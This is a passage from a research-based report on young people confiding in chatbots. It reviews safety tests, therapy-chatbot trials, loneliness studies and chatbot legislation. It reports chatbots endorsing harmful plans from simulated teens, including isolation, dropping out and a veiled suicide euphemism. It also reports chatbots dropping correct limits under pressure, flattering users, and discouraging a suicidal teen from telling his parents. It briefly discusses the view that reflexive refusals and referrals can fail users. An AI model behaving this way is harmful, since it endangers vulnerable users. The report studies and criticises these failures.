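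### Advice for an ordinary bad night

The memo's participants were probably right to be satisfied with the advice they got for everyday stress. The young woman who wrote to a chatbot at four in the morning got the 5-4-3-2-1 exercise, in which you name five things you can see, four you can touch, three you can hear, two you can smell and one you can taste. Hopelab notes that many mental health resources include versions of it. A chatbot can easily reproduce the exercise, and she loses only a few minutes if it doesn't help.

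Advice about other people is more difficult. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists noted that chatbots gave a lot of advice, which therapists typically don't do, and that some of it was generic, bossy or too strongly worded. One therapist objected that the chatbot Pi criticized a client's girlfriend with so little information about what had happened.

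The therapists disliked some of what the memo's participants were looking for. The soccer player wanted a list of things to try before kickoff, so a therapist's patient questions would have done little for him. But the teen girl who wanted to go "in-depth" might have been better off with those questions.

### An early test with fictional teenagers

The memo cites *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025), which tested chatbots' replies directly. Clark, of Boston University, wrote to ten chatbots, posing as three troubled teenagers: a depressed 15-year-old girl, a 16-year-old boy with mania, and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law. Each teenager asked the chatbots to support two bad ideas, and Clark pressed the chatbots to take a clear position.

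| Proposal | Chatbots in favor, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Stay in one's room for a month without human contact | 9 |
| Drop out of high school | 4 |
| Join one's AI friends "in eternity" | 3 |
| Date a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| Take a knife to school | 1 |
| Try cocaine | 0 |

Clark reports that the chatbots endorsed the proposals in 19 of 60 attempts, or 32%, although the counts for the individual proposals add up to 20. Three chatbots supported the girl's wish to join her AI friends, a euphemism for suicide that they may not have detected. All ten chatbots responded firmly when a teenager explicitly mentioned self-harm or drugs.

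As Hopelab writes, every chatbot in the study endorsed at least one harmful proposal, but six of the ten, including ChatGPT and Gemini, endorsed only one. For at least five of those six, it was the proposal to spend a month in the bedroom. The two AI companions did worst. The four chatbots marketed as therapeutic support did no better than ChatGPT and Gemini. Three endorsed one proposal each and the fourth endorsed three.

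Clark chose the chatbots and played all the teenagers. Clark also had only one conversation per scenario with each chatbot, so another attempt could have gone differently. The study is good evidence that these failures happened in 2025, but weak evidence of how common they were.

### What current chatbots still miss

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was a far larger test, covering 18 versions of current chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. An AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, adapting its messages to the chatbot's replies. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently, so that the teenager accepted an offer of help in one and refused it in another. A second AI model then graded the chatbots' replies on 22 safety criteria.

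The researchers ran everything twice. The second time, they used a standing prompt to tell the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and that it should put safety first and encourage support from trusted people. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without this prompt and 24.9% with it.

Each scenario had about nine versions, and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any of them, so these rates don't mean that 43% of conversations went wrong. When the researchers counted each version separately, the failure rate without the prompt was 20% for teenagers who accepted help and 24% for those who declined it. With the prompt, it was about 13% for both groups.

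The chatbots differed enormously, as the failure rates for five of them show:

| Chatbot | Urgent harm, no prompt | Urgent harm, with prompt | Medical and therapy limits, no prompt | Medical and therapy limits, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27% | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 44% | 27% | 39% | 19% |
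| Gemini 4 Argon | 53% | 30% | 71% | 44% |

Urgent harm includes suicide, self-harm, abuse and eating disorders. The medical and therapy criteria mostly concern staying within limits, for example by not diagnosing the teenager or giving personal advice about medication.

The prompt greatly reduced some kinds of failure. For example, the failure rate involving help with dangerous substance use fell from 56% to 22%. But when a teenager showed signs of suicide risk without mentioning suicide, the failure rate was 52% with or without the prompt. After a teenager disclosed recent self-harm, it stayed close to 75%. To pass the self-harm criterion, a chatbot had to check for injury and suicidal intent, so many failing replies may have been kind and otherwise sensible.

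One of the memo's participants shows why indirect signs matter. The young man with nobody to talk to told the researchers that he had felt "really empty" that night, "without a purpose or something like that," and so he went to ChatGPT. A clinician who heard this would probably ask whether he was in danger, though he may not have been. Hopelab doesn't report what ChatGPT replied.

Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots have become significantly better at handling direct statements from teenagers who want to die, and the latest models get nearly perfect scores on some older tests. Chatbots are weaker at handling hints, ambiguous remarks and signs spread over several messages, which is how adolescents often talk about suicide.

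### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Many chatbots write out some reasoning before they reply, and Mock and colleagues examined this text for nine of them. Identifying a risk seemed to help little unless the reasoning also included a complete plan for responding to it. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the criterion required, and 14% when the plan was complete.

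Sometimes a chatbot noticed a risk but deliberately left out a step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. Some of these failures are debatable, because a considerate friend might do the same, and the clinicians who worked on the test struggled to agree on how much to ask about risk without raising new worries.

Chatbots that abandon a correct answer under pressure are harder to excuse. Several of the chatbots in Clark's study raised concerns at first and then gave in. In the newer test, when a teenager kept pushing after a chatbot had set a limit, the failure rate rose by 11.8 percentage points for mental health diagnosis and 9.7 for medication advice. With the prompt, the increases were still 9.9 and 7.7 points. A girl who keeps asking whether she has bipolar disorder can often get an answer from a chatbot that rightly refused at first.

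These results may not match what teenagers get on their phones, because Mock and colleagues used the developer connection rather than the apps. An app's answers might be closer to those in the tests with the prompt if it identifies the user as 15, and closer to those in the tests without the prompt if it treats the user as an adult.

The teenagers were also simulated. *DistressBench* (2026), another test based on simulated crisis conversations, warns that it doesn't measure real-world harm and that a high score doesn't make a chatbot fit for use as a mental health product.

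Reports from real teenagers are more alarming but hard to interpret. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure seems very high, given how reliably general-purpose chatbots refuse explicit requests for help with self-harm. Some respondents may have used AI companions, which handle such conversations worse, and some teenagers give shocking answers in surveys for fun. Even if only a small fraction of the reports are accurate, the problem is serious.

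### How often do chatbots send users to people?

Alikhan told Hepburn that 41% of those in the Surgo survey who had used AI for their mental health did not report that it had encouraged them to get professional help. This is a share of users, not conversations, and it depends on what they remembered, so it doesn't show that a chatbot "failed 41% of the time," as MindSite News put it. Some of these users were already seeing a professional, and others may have asked about something that didn't call for one.

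In one case in Clark's test, the chatbots clearly should have sent the teenager to an adult. The 14-year-old said that a teacher had asked him out, and six of the ten chatbots didn't suggest telling an adult. All ten suggested it when the same boy was afraid of enemies at school.

Failing to encourage a suicidal teenager to seek help from family or a professional can have terrible consequences. Zuromski and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations in which a chatbot discussed suicide with him but didn't encourage him to talk to his family or a professional. A 16-year-old died in 2025 after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts.

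However, referring someone to a crisis line is often not enough. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none reported calling one, and some found the referral distressing. Nobody has studied whether teenagers follow such referrals. All four researchers work for Crisis Text Line, which runs a crisis service, yet they consider a referral only the bare minimum.

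Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that refusals and crisis referrals may protect companies while failing to meet a teenager's immediate needs. They want general-purpose chatbots to connect users with evidence-based support. For someone who is miserable but not in danger, that could mean a short exercise now and help finding a counselor later.

### Trials of chatbots built for therapy

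Controlled trials have found benefits from some chatbots designed for mental health. In 2017, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile randomly assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28 to either Woebot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioral therapy, or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more in the Woebot group, while anxiety had fallen in both. The researchers didn't follow participants after that.

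Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested a more modern system in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They gave about half of 210 adults access to Therabot, a language model they had trained for therapy, for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. On a 27-point depression scale, scores fell by about six points in the Therabot group and by less than three in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, the Therabot group still showed greater improvement.

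Neither trial included anyone under 18, and neither is good evidence about ChatGPT. Woebot used replies its makers had written in advance. Therabot generated its own, but staff reviewed its messages and could step in after an inappropriate one. Nobody does that for a teenager using a general-purpose chatbot. Heinz and colleagues also excluded people who were actively suicidal, so their results don't cover the situations in which a bad reply is most dangerous.

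The comparison groups matter too. Doing better than a waiting list is easier than doing better than a counselor or a good friend, partly because people on a waiting list know they are not getting treatment yet. The participants had also signed up for several weeks of treatment, whereas many young people ask chatbots for advice only occasionally. A therapy program would have little effect on someone who used it that rarely.

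## What does constant availability do to friendships, loneliness and mental health?

The memo's fourth reason for confiding in a chatbot is that it answers within seconds at any hour. The young woman who asked for help with stress at four in the morning could hardly have phoned anyone, and the young man who felt empty one night had nobody to talk to anyway. The young woman who goes to ChatGPT first has people she can ask, but they can take two or three days to reply.

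Her case is most relevant to friendship. If ChatGPT helps her on Tuesday, a friend who calls on Thursday may never know anything was wrong. Friends who take two days to reply may also not realize a message is urgent.

Instant replies from a chatbot had a downside for another participant, a young adult who "started to get really irritated" when friends didn't answer fast. Hopelab suggests that constant availability may change what young people expect of others, and wonders what they will come to think a good friend is. Texting probably made people impatient long before chatbots did. The participant described this in the past tense and said it "wasn't good for me," so they may have noticed the problem and cut back.

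### Do teenagers lose practice with people?

In the memo, Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving also worry about the longer term, asking which social and emotional abilities are "left to atrophy" when young people habitually take their feelings to a chatbot. Adolescents develop these abilities largely through relationships. Asking for help, putting up with friction and making up after a quarrel all seem to need practice.

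Ha and colleagues make the same argument, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026). They call the replacement of human conversations "relational displacement" and argue that teenagers who avoid difficult discussions with friends, relatives or partners may miss chances to learn skills that protect against depression, anxiety and loneliness.

Cindy Liu of Harvard Medical School and her coauthors start from attachment theory, which holds that people get their sense of safety from caregivers and other close relationships. According to NBC Palm Springs' *The Robot Friend?* (2026), they worry that teenagers who work through their feelings with a technology that mostly validates them may struggle to build resilience and empathy. Their article is a perspective, in which experts argue for a view, although the broadcaster calls it a study.

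In the podcast episode *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, hosted by Laine Perfas (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry says a friend sometimes needs to tell you to get out of bed, or that you did something wrong and should apologize. People don't like hearing this, she says, but it is how they grow "socially and morally."

The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much practice a teenager loses. If two boys each move five difficult conversations a year from people to a chatbot, the one who used to have 50 probably loses very little practice, while the one who used to have five loses all of it. If the worry is right, the harm would fall mainly on young people who already confide in others the least, and it could easily be missed in an average across all users.

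It also depends on the skill. Someone can use a chatbot to practice putting a feeling into words. Asking for help is harder to practice that way, because a chatbot is never busy or tired of the subject, so the user doesn't risk being turned away. Making up after a quarrel requires another person who was hurt.

Hopelab also considers the opposite possibility, that support from chatbots might make young people more resilient, more sensitive or more honest with each other. Its best examples are participants who wanted help with an awkward talk at work or an email to a grieving friend. Someone who doesn't know what to write to a grieving friend may well write nothing, so a draft from ChatGPT could help them get in touch.

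Such preparation helps only if the conversation then takes place and the chatbot's advice is fair to the other person. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval from a chatbot made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict, so a chatbot could also discourage a girl from apologizing.

### Students who turn to AI for support are worse off on average

The Jed Foundation surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gives their ages as 9 to 17.

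In a preview of the results, The Jed Foundation (2026) reported that nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. Nearly a third used it for advice about relationships or solving problems, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship. Students who used AI in any of these ways were more likely to have poor mental health, felt lonelier and had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviors. The preview doesn't include the size of these differences.

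Three in five is far more than the national surveys found. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because a stressed student who uses ChatGPT to finish an essay the night before it is due could truthfully say yes without using it to cope with the stress. Other uses fall between schoolwork and emotional support. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?"

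The sample was also unusual because all the students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the foundation's own programs, which work on mental health and suicide prevention. These schools may have joined because they were already worried about their students. In this survey, middle school students were more likely than high school students to use AI when sad, stressed or lonely, the reverse of the age pattern in the national surveys.

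A much larger study found a similar link with mental health. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* reports that about one in five had used chatbots for emotional support. Of those, 57.7% met the criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. The students who had used chatbots this way also felt lonelier and less valued by other people.

Serious problems were about twice as common among students who used AI for support. When the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, feeling valued and use of AI for schoolwork, the difference shrank to 26%, so most of the original gap was associated with those factors. The 26% could still be too low an estimate of any harm. If chatbots make students lonelier, and loneliness causes emotional problems, adjusting for loneliness removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

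The figures also imply that only about a third of the students with serious emotional problems had used AI for support. In the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, Kamilla Bonnesen, who helped design the study, says the results don't mean AI is causing these struggles. She suggests treating this use as a possible sign that a young person needs more human support. It would be an imperfect sign, because about four in ten of the students who used AI this way did not have serious emotional problems.

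Poor mental health seems to be linked to emotional use of AI rather than to AI use in general. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study in which young adults who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less of both and were less lonely. Emotional use was linked to loneliness only among the young men. This pattern makes it unlikely that time spent with chatbots is harmful in itself, but it can't show whether emotional conversations do harm, since unhappy people have more reason to start them.

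### Lonely users usually have friends

Gallup worked with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital to survey more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about their friendships. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice, and that the 33% who had used it as a companion were lonelier.

Most of the 33% of respondents who used AI as a companion also had a strong friendship in person. About 93% of all respondents had at least one such friendship. Even if the remaining 7% all used AI as a companion, that would leave 26 of the 33 percentage points, so at least about 79% of the people with an AI companion also had a strong friendship in person. People with a close friend can still be lonely, especially if the friend is slow to reply.

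In most countries, people with AI companions were more likely to give the relationship a medium rating than a high or low one. Almost half of the users in Australia rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland. The researchers warn against comparing these ratings with ratings of human friends, because people may expect different things from each.

In the survey, six in ten respondents often or always scrolled through online content, such as short videos, when lonely, and respondents found scrolling about as helpful against loneliness as spending time with someone. Those with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, but the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Scrolling can evidently help for an evening without making a person less lonely in general, and the same may be true of a chatbot.

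A British survey also suggests that AI gives fairly limited relief from loneliness. *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*, from BACP, the professional body for counselors and psychotherapists, reports that 46% of young people had used AI instead of reaching out to a person, but only 25% said AI had made them feel less lonely. The two groups may not overlap completely, and some of the 46% may have wanted help with something other than loneliness.

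### Which comes first?

Suppose one girl moves to a new school and starts talking to ChatGPT because she is lonely. Another talks to ChatGPT every evening, stops calling her friends and becomes lonely as a result. A third breaks up with her boyfriend, which leaves her lonely and also keeps her up at night talking to ChatGPT on her phone. Researchers who survey each girl only once will record three lonely chatbot users and won't be able to tell these cases apart.

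In the Jed Foundation's survey, students reported their *history* of suicidal thoughts and attempts, some of which probably came before they had ever used a chatbot. A 17-year-old who took part was about 13 or 14 when OpenAI released ChatGPT. An attempt at age 12 can't have resulted from using it, though it may be a reason the student uses it now. The headline *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) is accurate, but many readers will take "link" to mean that AI use came first. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the direction of the link is unclear.

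Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who wasn't involved in the survey, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest that children with worse mental health seek out AI for help, and that using it may then make their problems worse. Her own team's study of middle schoolers in one state was still unpublished at the end of October.

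If Maheux is right, loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other, but loneliness wouldn't necessarily rise without limit. If each added point of loneliness led to enough chatbot use to add another 0.2 points, a girl whose loneliness rose by one point after a move would end up 1.25 points lonelier (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …). The chatbot use would account for a fifth of that increase, and the move for the rest.

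Researchers can partly separate the two directions by questioning the same people repeatedly to see whether heavier chatbot users later become lonelier and whether lonelier people later use chatbots more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* did this with more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months.

The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt. So the study found some evidence for each direction, but it did not find both with the same measure, which a spiral would require. The broader measure is probably more reliable,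 though its stability may make it miss short spells of loneliness.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The study is especially relevant because its participants were minors. But it examined dependence, which goes beyond ordinary use, and it appeared in 2024, when chatbots were less capable and remembered less about their users.

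Both studies found that unhappy or disconnected people turn to chatbots more, but only one found that chatbot use predicts later loneliness, and only on one measure. So the evidence is stronger that distress leads to chatbot use than the reverse. Even repeated surveys can mislead, though, because someone whose closest friend is drifting away might use ChatGPT more in March and be lonelier by July even if the chatbot had no effect.

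### What happens when researchers assign people to use a chatbot

Randomly assigning people to different kinds of use avoids this problem. The largest such experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, or about 11 per person per day. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

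The researchers assigned participants to type or to talk to a chatbot with a neutral or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Neither the mode nor the topic made a significant difference to loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. With about 327 people assigned to each kind of topic, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of around 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. So talking to ChatGPT about personal matters for four weeks is unlikely to have made adults much lonelier than talking to it about other things.

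People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, though news reports often present this as the result of a randomized experiment. The finding has the same weakness as the surveys, since lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

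Other experiments included such a group, and at least one found a benefit. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, another guest on the podcast with Perry, led the research for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). In one experiment, a short session with an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos. In another, loneliness fell after daily sessions throughout a week. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect.

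The benefit may not last, or may compare less well with that of talking to a person once the two have had time to get to know each other. At the University of British Columbia, Li, Folk and colleagues assigned about 300 first-year students to spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot or writing a brief daily journal. Loneliness fell among those who texted a fellow student, but the chatbot did no better than the journal.

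This is the more useful comparison for the memo's participants, who are close to these students in age and talk to chatbots more than once. The human support was modest, since the fellow students were strangers with no training and presumably no special talent for comforting people. But a stranger at the same university can become a friend, and new students especially need friends. A chatbot might compare better for someone who already has friends and only wants help at four in the morning.

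The two results may also be compatible. A conversation with a chatbot could make someone feel less lonely that evening, as in the work De Freitas led, without changing how many people they know two weeks later. The young woman whose friends were slow to respond wanted immediate relief, and nothing in these experiments suggests she was wrong to expect it.

### Long-term effects and the friends who are no longer asked

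None of these experiments included anyone who was clearly a child, and the longest lasted four weeks. The developmental worry is about habits that form over years. A child who was 13 when ChatGPT came out four years ago is now 17, so nobody could yet have followed such children into adulthood to see whether they keep friends as easily as earlier generations did. By the time someone does, the chatbots these children grew up with will be long out of date.

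*Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps*, a 2026 review of research on chatbots built specifically for young people's mental health, found that none of the studies it covered had systematically measured harmful effects, although all the apps had safety features such as crisis detection.

Zuromski and colleagues want researchers to follow young chatbot users over time, including teenagers who have recently been in the hospital with suicidal thoughts. They propose measuring use and mood often enough to catch short-term changes, and recording whether participants get treatment, since a chatbot might delay it. Such studies could also find benefits, as a small proportion of AI companion users have said that a companion kept them from attempting suicide.

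Researchers have paid less attention to how this affects the friends. Hopelab asks what it means for young people when their friends no longer seek them out or need them for emotional support. The young adult whose friend had just been through a breakup was giving that friend a rest. But people often enjoy helping more than those who ask for help expect, and a teenager whose friends never ask for help may feel less important to them. The students in Ontario who used AI for support felt less valued by others, but nobody has asked whether their friends also felt less valued.

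A comparison of chatbot users with nonusers could miss this effect. Suppose half the students in each group of friends start taking half of their troubles to a chatbot. Students would then ask one another for support about a quarter less often. Users and nonusers would both receive fewer of these requests, because the loss depends on whether a student's friends use a chatbot. The comparison would therefore find no difference in how often friends ask them for help.

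Assigning individual students to stop using chatbots wouldn't solve this, since most of their friends would keep using them. Researchers would have to assign whole classes or schools, and ask students how often others came to them for help as well as how often they asked for it. Existing school bans on AI would be a poor comparison if they cover only the school day, because they wouldn't affect the messages students send at night.

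## What should families, schools, companies and lawmakers do?

The memo ends by calling for AI that complements human connection instead of competing with it, and for people who are easier to talk to. Hopelab warns that adults who only try to limit the risks may push young people away from AI "without offering better human alternatives." It wants families, schools, community organizations and mental health services to have the resources to be less judgmental and more consistently available.

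This is more a direction than a plan, because Hopelab doesn't propose a program or say who would pay for one. But the six reasons are useful for checking other people's proposals. For example, taking ChatGPT away from the young adult with the heartbroken friend would not have made that friend more ready to listen.

| Response | Reason it could address | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and parents say outright that they want to hear about troubles | Not burdening others | Some listeners really are worn out |
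| Parents react calmly to bad news | No judgment | No help to a teenager whose family is hostile |
| Counselors or peer groups with similar experiences | Feeling understood | Many schools have nobody suitable |
| Text lines and evening counseling | Availability | Costs money, and is slower than a chatbot |
| Less sycophantic chatbots | A neutral view | The chatbot still hears only one side |
| Adults learn specific coping techniques | Concrete advice | Many problems need more than a technique |
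| Age limits and time limits | None | The need remains |
| Alerts to parents about self-harm | None | May deter teenagers who want privacy |

The last two could still be worthwhile because they aim to prevent harm rather than meet a need. However, an age limit of 18 would not apply to most of the people quoted in the memo, who were young adults.

### Families and schools

KRDO reports that 61% of young people say their parents rarely or never talk to them about AI, and 53% say the same of teachers. In *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond* (2026), Figueroa notes that 64% of teens use chatbots but only 51% of parents think their teen does. She asked a 15-year-old boy what he would have done about health symptoms without a chatbot. He said he would probably have gone to his mother, as he used to with everything, or perhaps to a professional.

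Parents who want their teenager to come to them again would do better to start with questions than with a warning. Most parents disapprove of using chatbots for emotional support, and a teenager who gets a lecture will conclude that the chatbot was the safer choice. Asking what the chatbot said and whether it helped at least keeps the conversation going.

How a parent should respond depends on what the teenager wants, which the parent can't know without asking. When Kale is overwhelmed, they want someone to acknowledge the feeling before trying to fix it. They don't want to be told that they are overreacting or what to do next. The soccer player, however, wanted something to try before the game.

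Parents will find it harder to match a chatbot's availability. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) describes a hypothetical girl who is awake at 2 a.m. worrying about a friend. She writes to a chatbot instead of waking her parents, and 20 minutes later she is calm enough to sleep. Her parents could tell her that she can wake them, but she probably still wouldn't do it over a small worry. That seems fine as long as she would over a big one.

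Schools could teach how chatbots flatter people and what companies do with chats. A general warning may not achieve much, since people in experiments were swayed just as much by replies labeled as AI, and some teenagers confide in chatbots despite worrying about their data. It might work better to have students describe the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side, and see whether it agrees with both. Hopelab also asks what young people already do to compensate for chatbots' flaws. The girl who complained of "pandering" might be better than most adults at teaching other students about flattery.

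### What parents will accept

Parents are wary even of chatbots built for treatment. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) describes a national survey of 572 parents with a child aged 5 to 17, in which 76% were "not comfortable at all" or "not too comfortable" with AI-powered treatment for their children. *JAMA Pediatrics* published the results in November 2026, but the researchers surveyed the parents a year earlier, so opinion may have changed since.

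The parents cared most about accurate diagnosis, empathy, a medical professional's recommendation and confidentiality. They ranked cost, flexible scheduling and waiting time lower. Young people in the memo cared much more about speed, perhaps because they were the ones waiting. A parent of a five-year-old may have had no reason to think about waiting lists yet. Parents whose child had received behavioral therapy in the past year were more comfortable with the idea, but using chatbots for everyday things made no difference.

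The survey suggests that many parents would turn off emotional conversations with chatbots if a law gave them the controls, although it was about treatment and doesn't show what they think of a breathing exercise from ChatGPT. If a teenager talks to a chatbot because of trouble at home, turning off those conversations could remove the only place they ask for help.

### What companies have done

The main companies have added several protections for minors since 2025. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, send the alerts about acute distress and also let a parent with a linked account set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and giving those who seem to be under 18 a more restricted version. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats with its characters in November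 2025. Anthropic's terms have required users of Claude to be adults, but this excludes only minors who state or otherwise reveal their age.

There is little independent evidence on whether any of this works. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science found in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing, incident reporting and effective safeguards. The SAFE-Teen study comes closest to testing age estimation. In it, telling chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first made failures less common overall, but not when teenagers only hinted at suicide.

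Age estimation also makes mistakes. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are minors and the software misclassifies 10% of minors and 10% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, it would correctly identify 90 minors, miss 10, and treat 90 adults as minors, so half of the restricted accounts would belong to adults. That is tolerable if the restriction is a gentler style and more attention to risk, but it is a much bigger problem if those adults lose access or have to upload identification.

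MacPhee and Sgaier want chatbots to pass young people on to human care, but point out that AI systems have an incentive to keep users engaged. JCOTS is skeptical of leaving this to companies because it considers social media companies' voluntary commitments largely ineffective. Governments have begun to put more pressure on companies. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect young users of AI companions. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults.

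### The GUARD Act and its rivals in Congress

The best-known federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would also face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026).

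The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. It still needed a full Senate vote, and JCOTS reported in August that no federal chatbot law had passed. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad.

Accounts of the bill differ on which chatbots would have to verify users' ages. Northwestern University's news service, Medill (2026), reports that all chatbots would, while JCOTS describes the requirement as applying to AI companions. The difference matters because the memo's participants mostly talked about ChatGPT. If the bill's limits apply only to products sold as companions, a 15-year-old could still ask ChatGPT about a quarrel.

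JCOTS argues that lawmakers shouldn't distinguish between the two kinds of product, because the harms come from the underlying technology and from design features that both share. Its proposed definition covers every AI chatbot, with exemptions for those that demonstrate safeguards or lack risky features such as memory between conversations.

The House of Representatives has chosen a milder approach. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House overwhelmingly approved a children's online safety package on June 29. It would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours. A Senate committee has since advanced its own proposals, and several senators call the House package "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online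 Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Another House bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also block states from passing laws on the matters it covers.

### What the states require

JCOTS counted 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, after legislators in 34 states had introduced about 100 bills. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports 12 states for the same month, probably because of a narrower definition. Most of the proposals would require chatbots to disclose at intervals that they aren't human, bar them from posing as licensed medical professionals, and require them to refer users in a crisis to services such as a suicide hotline. They would also require companies to report on safety and set stricter rules for minors.

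California and New York have gone furthest:

| Law | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | AI companions must make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts, and remind all users every three hours that they aren't human |
| California, 2025 | Companion chatbots need a suicide and self-harm protocol; minors get disclosures and a break reminder every three hours |
| California, September 2026 | Time limits for minors, alerts to parents about threats of self-harm, published yearly risk assessments, independent audits |
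| New York, October 2026 | Twelve banned features for under-18s, age checks, penalties of up to $25,000 per violation |

New York's newest law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and relates most directly to the memo's reasons why young people use chatbots for emotional support. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), a companion chatbot may not use flattery, encourage secrecy, or suggest to a child that it has emotions or an actual relationship with them. Governor Kathy Hochul said chatbots would also no longer be able to keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health.

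These rules would change the behavior that made a young man feel ChatGPT had been through the same thing. Limits on memory might also make replies more honest, since chatbots that know something about a user are more likely to agree when they shouldn't. But young people would also lose some of what they valued. For example, a girl who described her panic attacks to a chatbot one week would have to explain them again the next.

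Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told ABC News that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined. She said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." If a chatbot tells a nervous soccer player that he has clearly worked hard, that could be encouragement or flattery.

California relies more on requiring companies to assess and document risks. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the new law, which could make companies liable if they fail to act on a threat of self-harm. The mandatory alerts to parents may save some lives, but they may also teach teenagers to avoid certain words, as some already do with therapists who might tell their parents.

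Exemptions could weaken many of the state laws. Many advocacy groups stopped supporting California's 2025 law after legislators made changes that industry had asked for, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. JCOTS warns that the long lists of exemptions may cover mainstream chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes how technology companies have tried to get wording that excludes some of their key products. Enforcement mostly falls to state attorneys general, who often have too few staff.

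### Do reminders that a chatbot isn't human help?

The case for reminders is that people are less likely to depend on a chatbot if they are regularly reminded that it isn't a person. Reminders also cost little and let users keep chatting, so legislators can easily agree on them.

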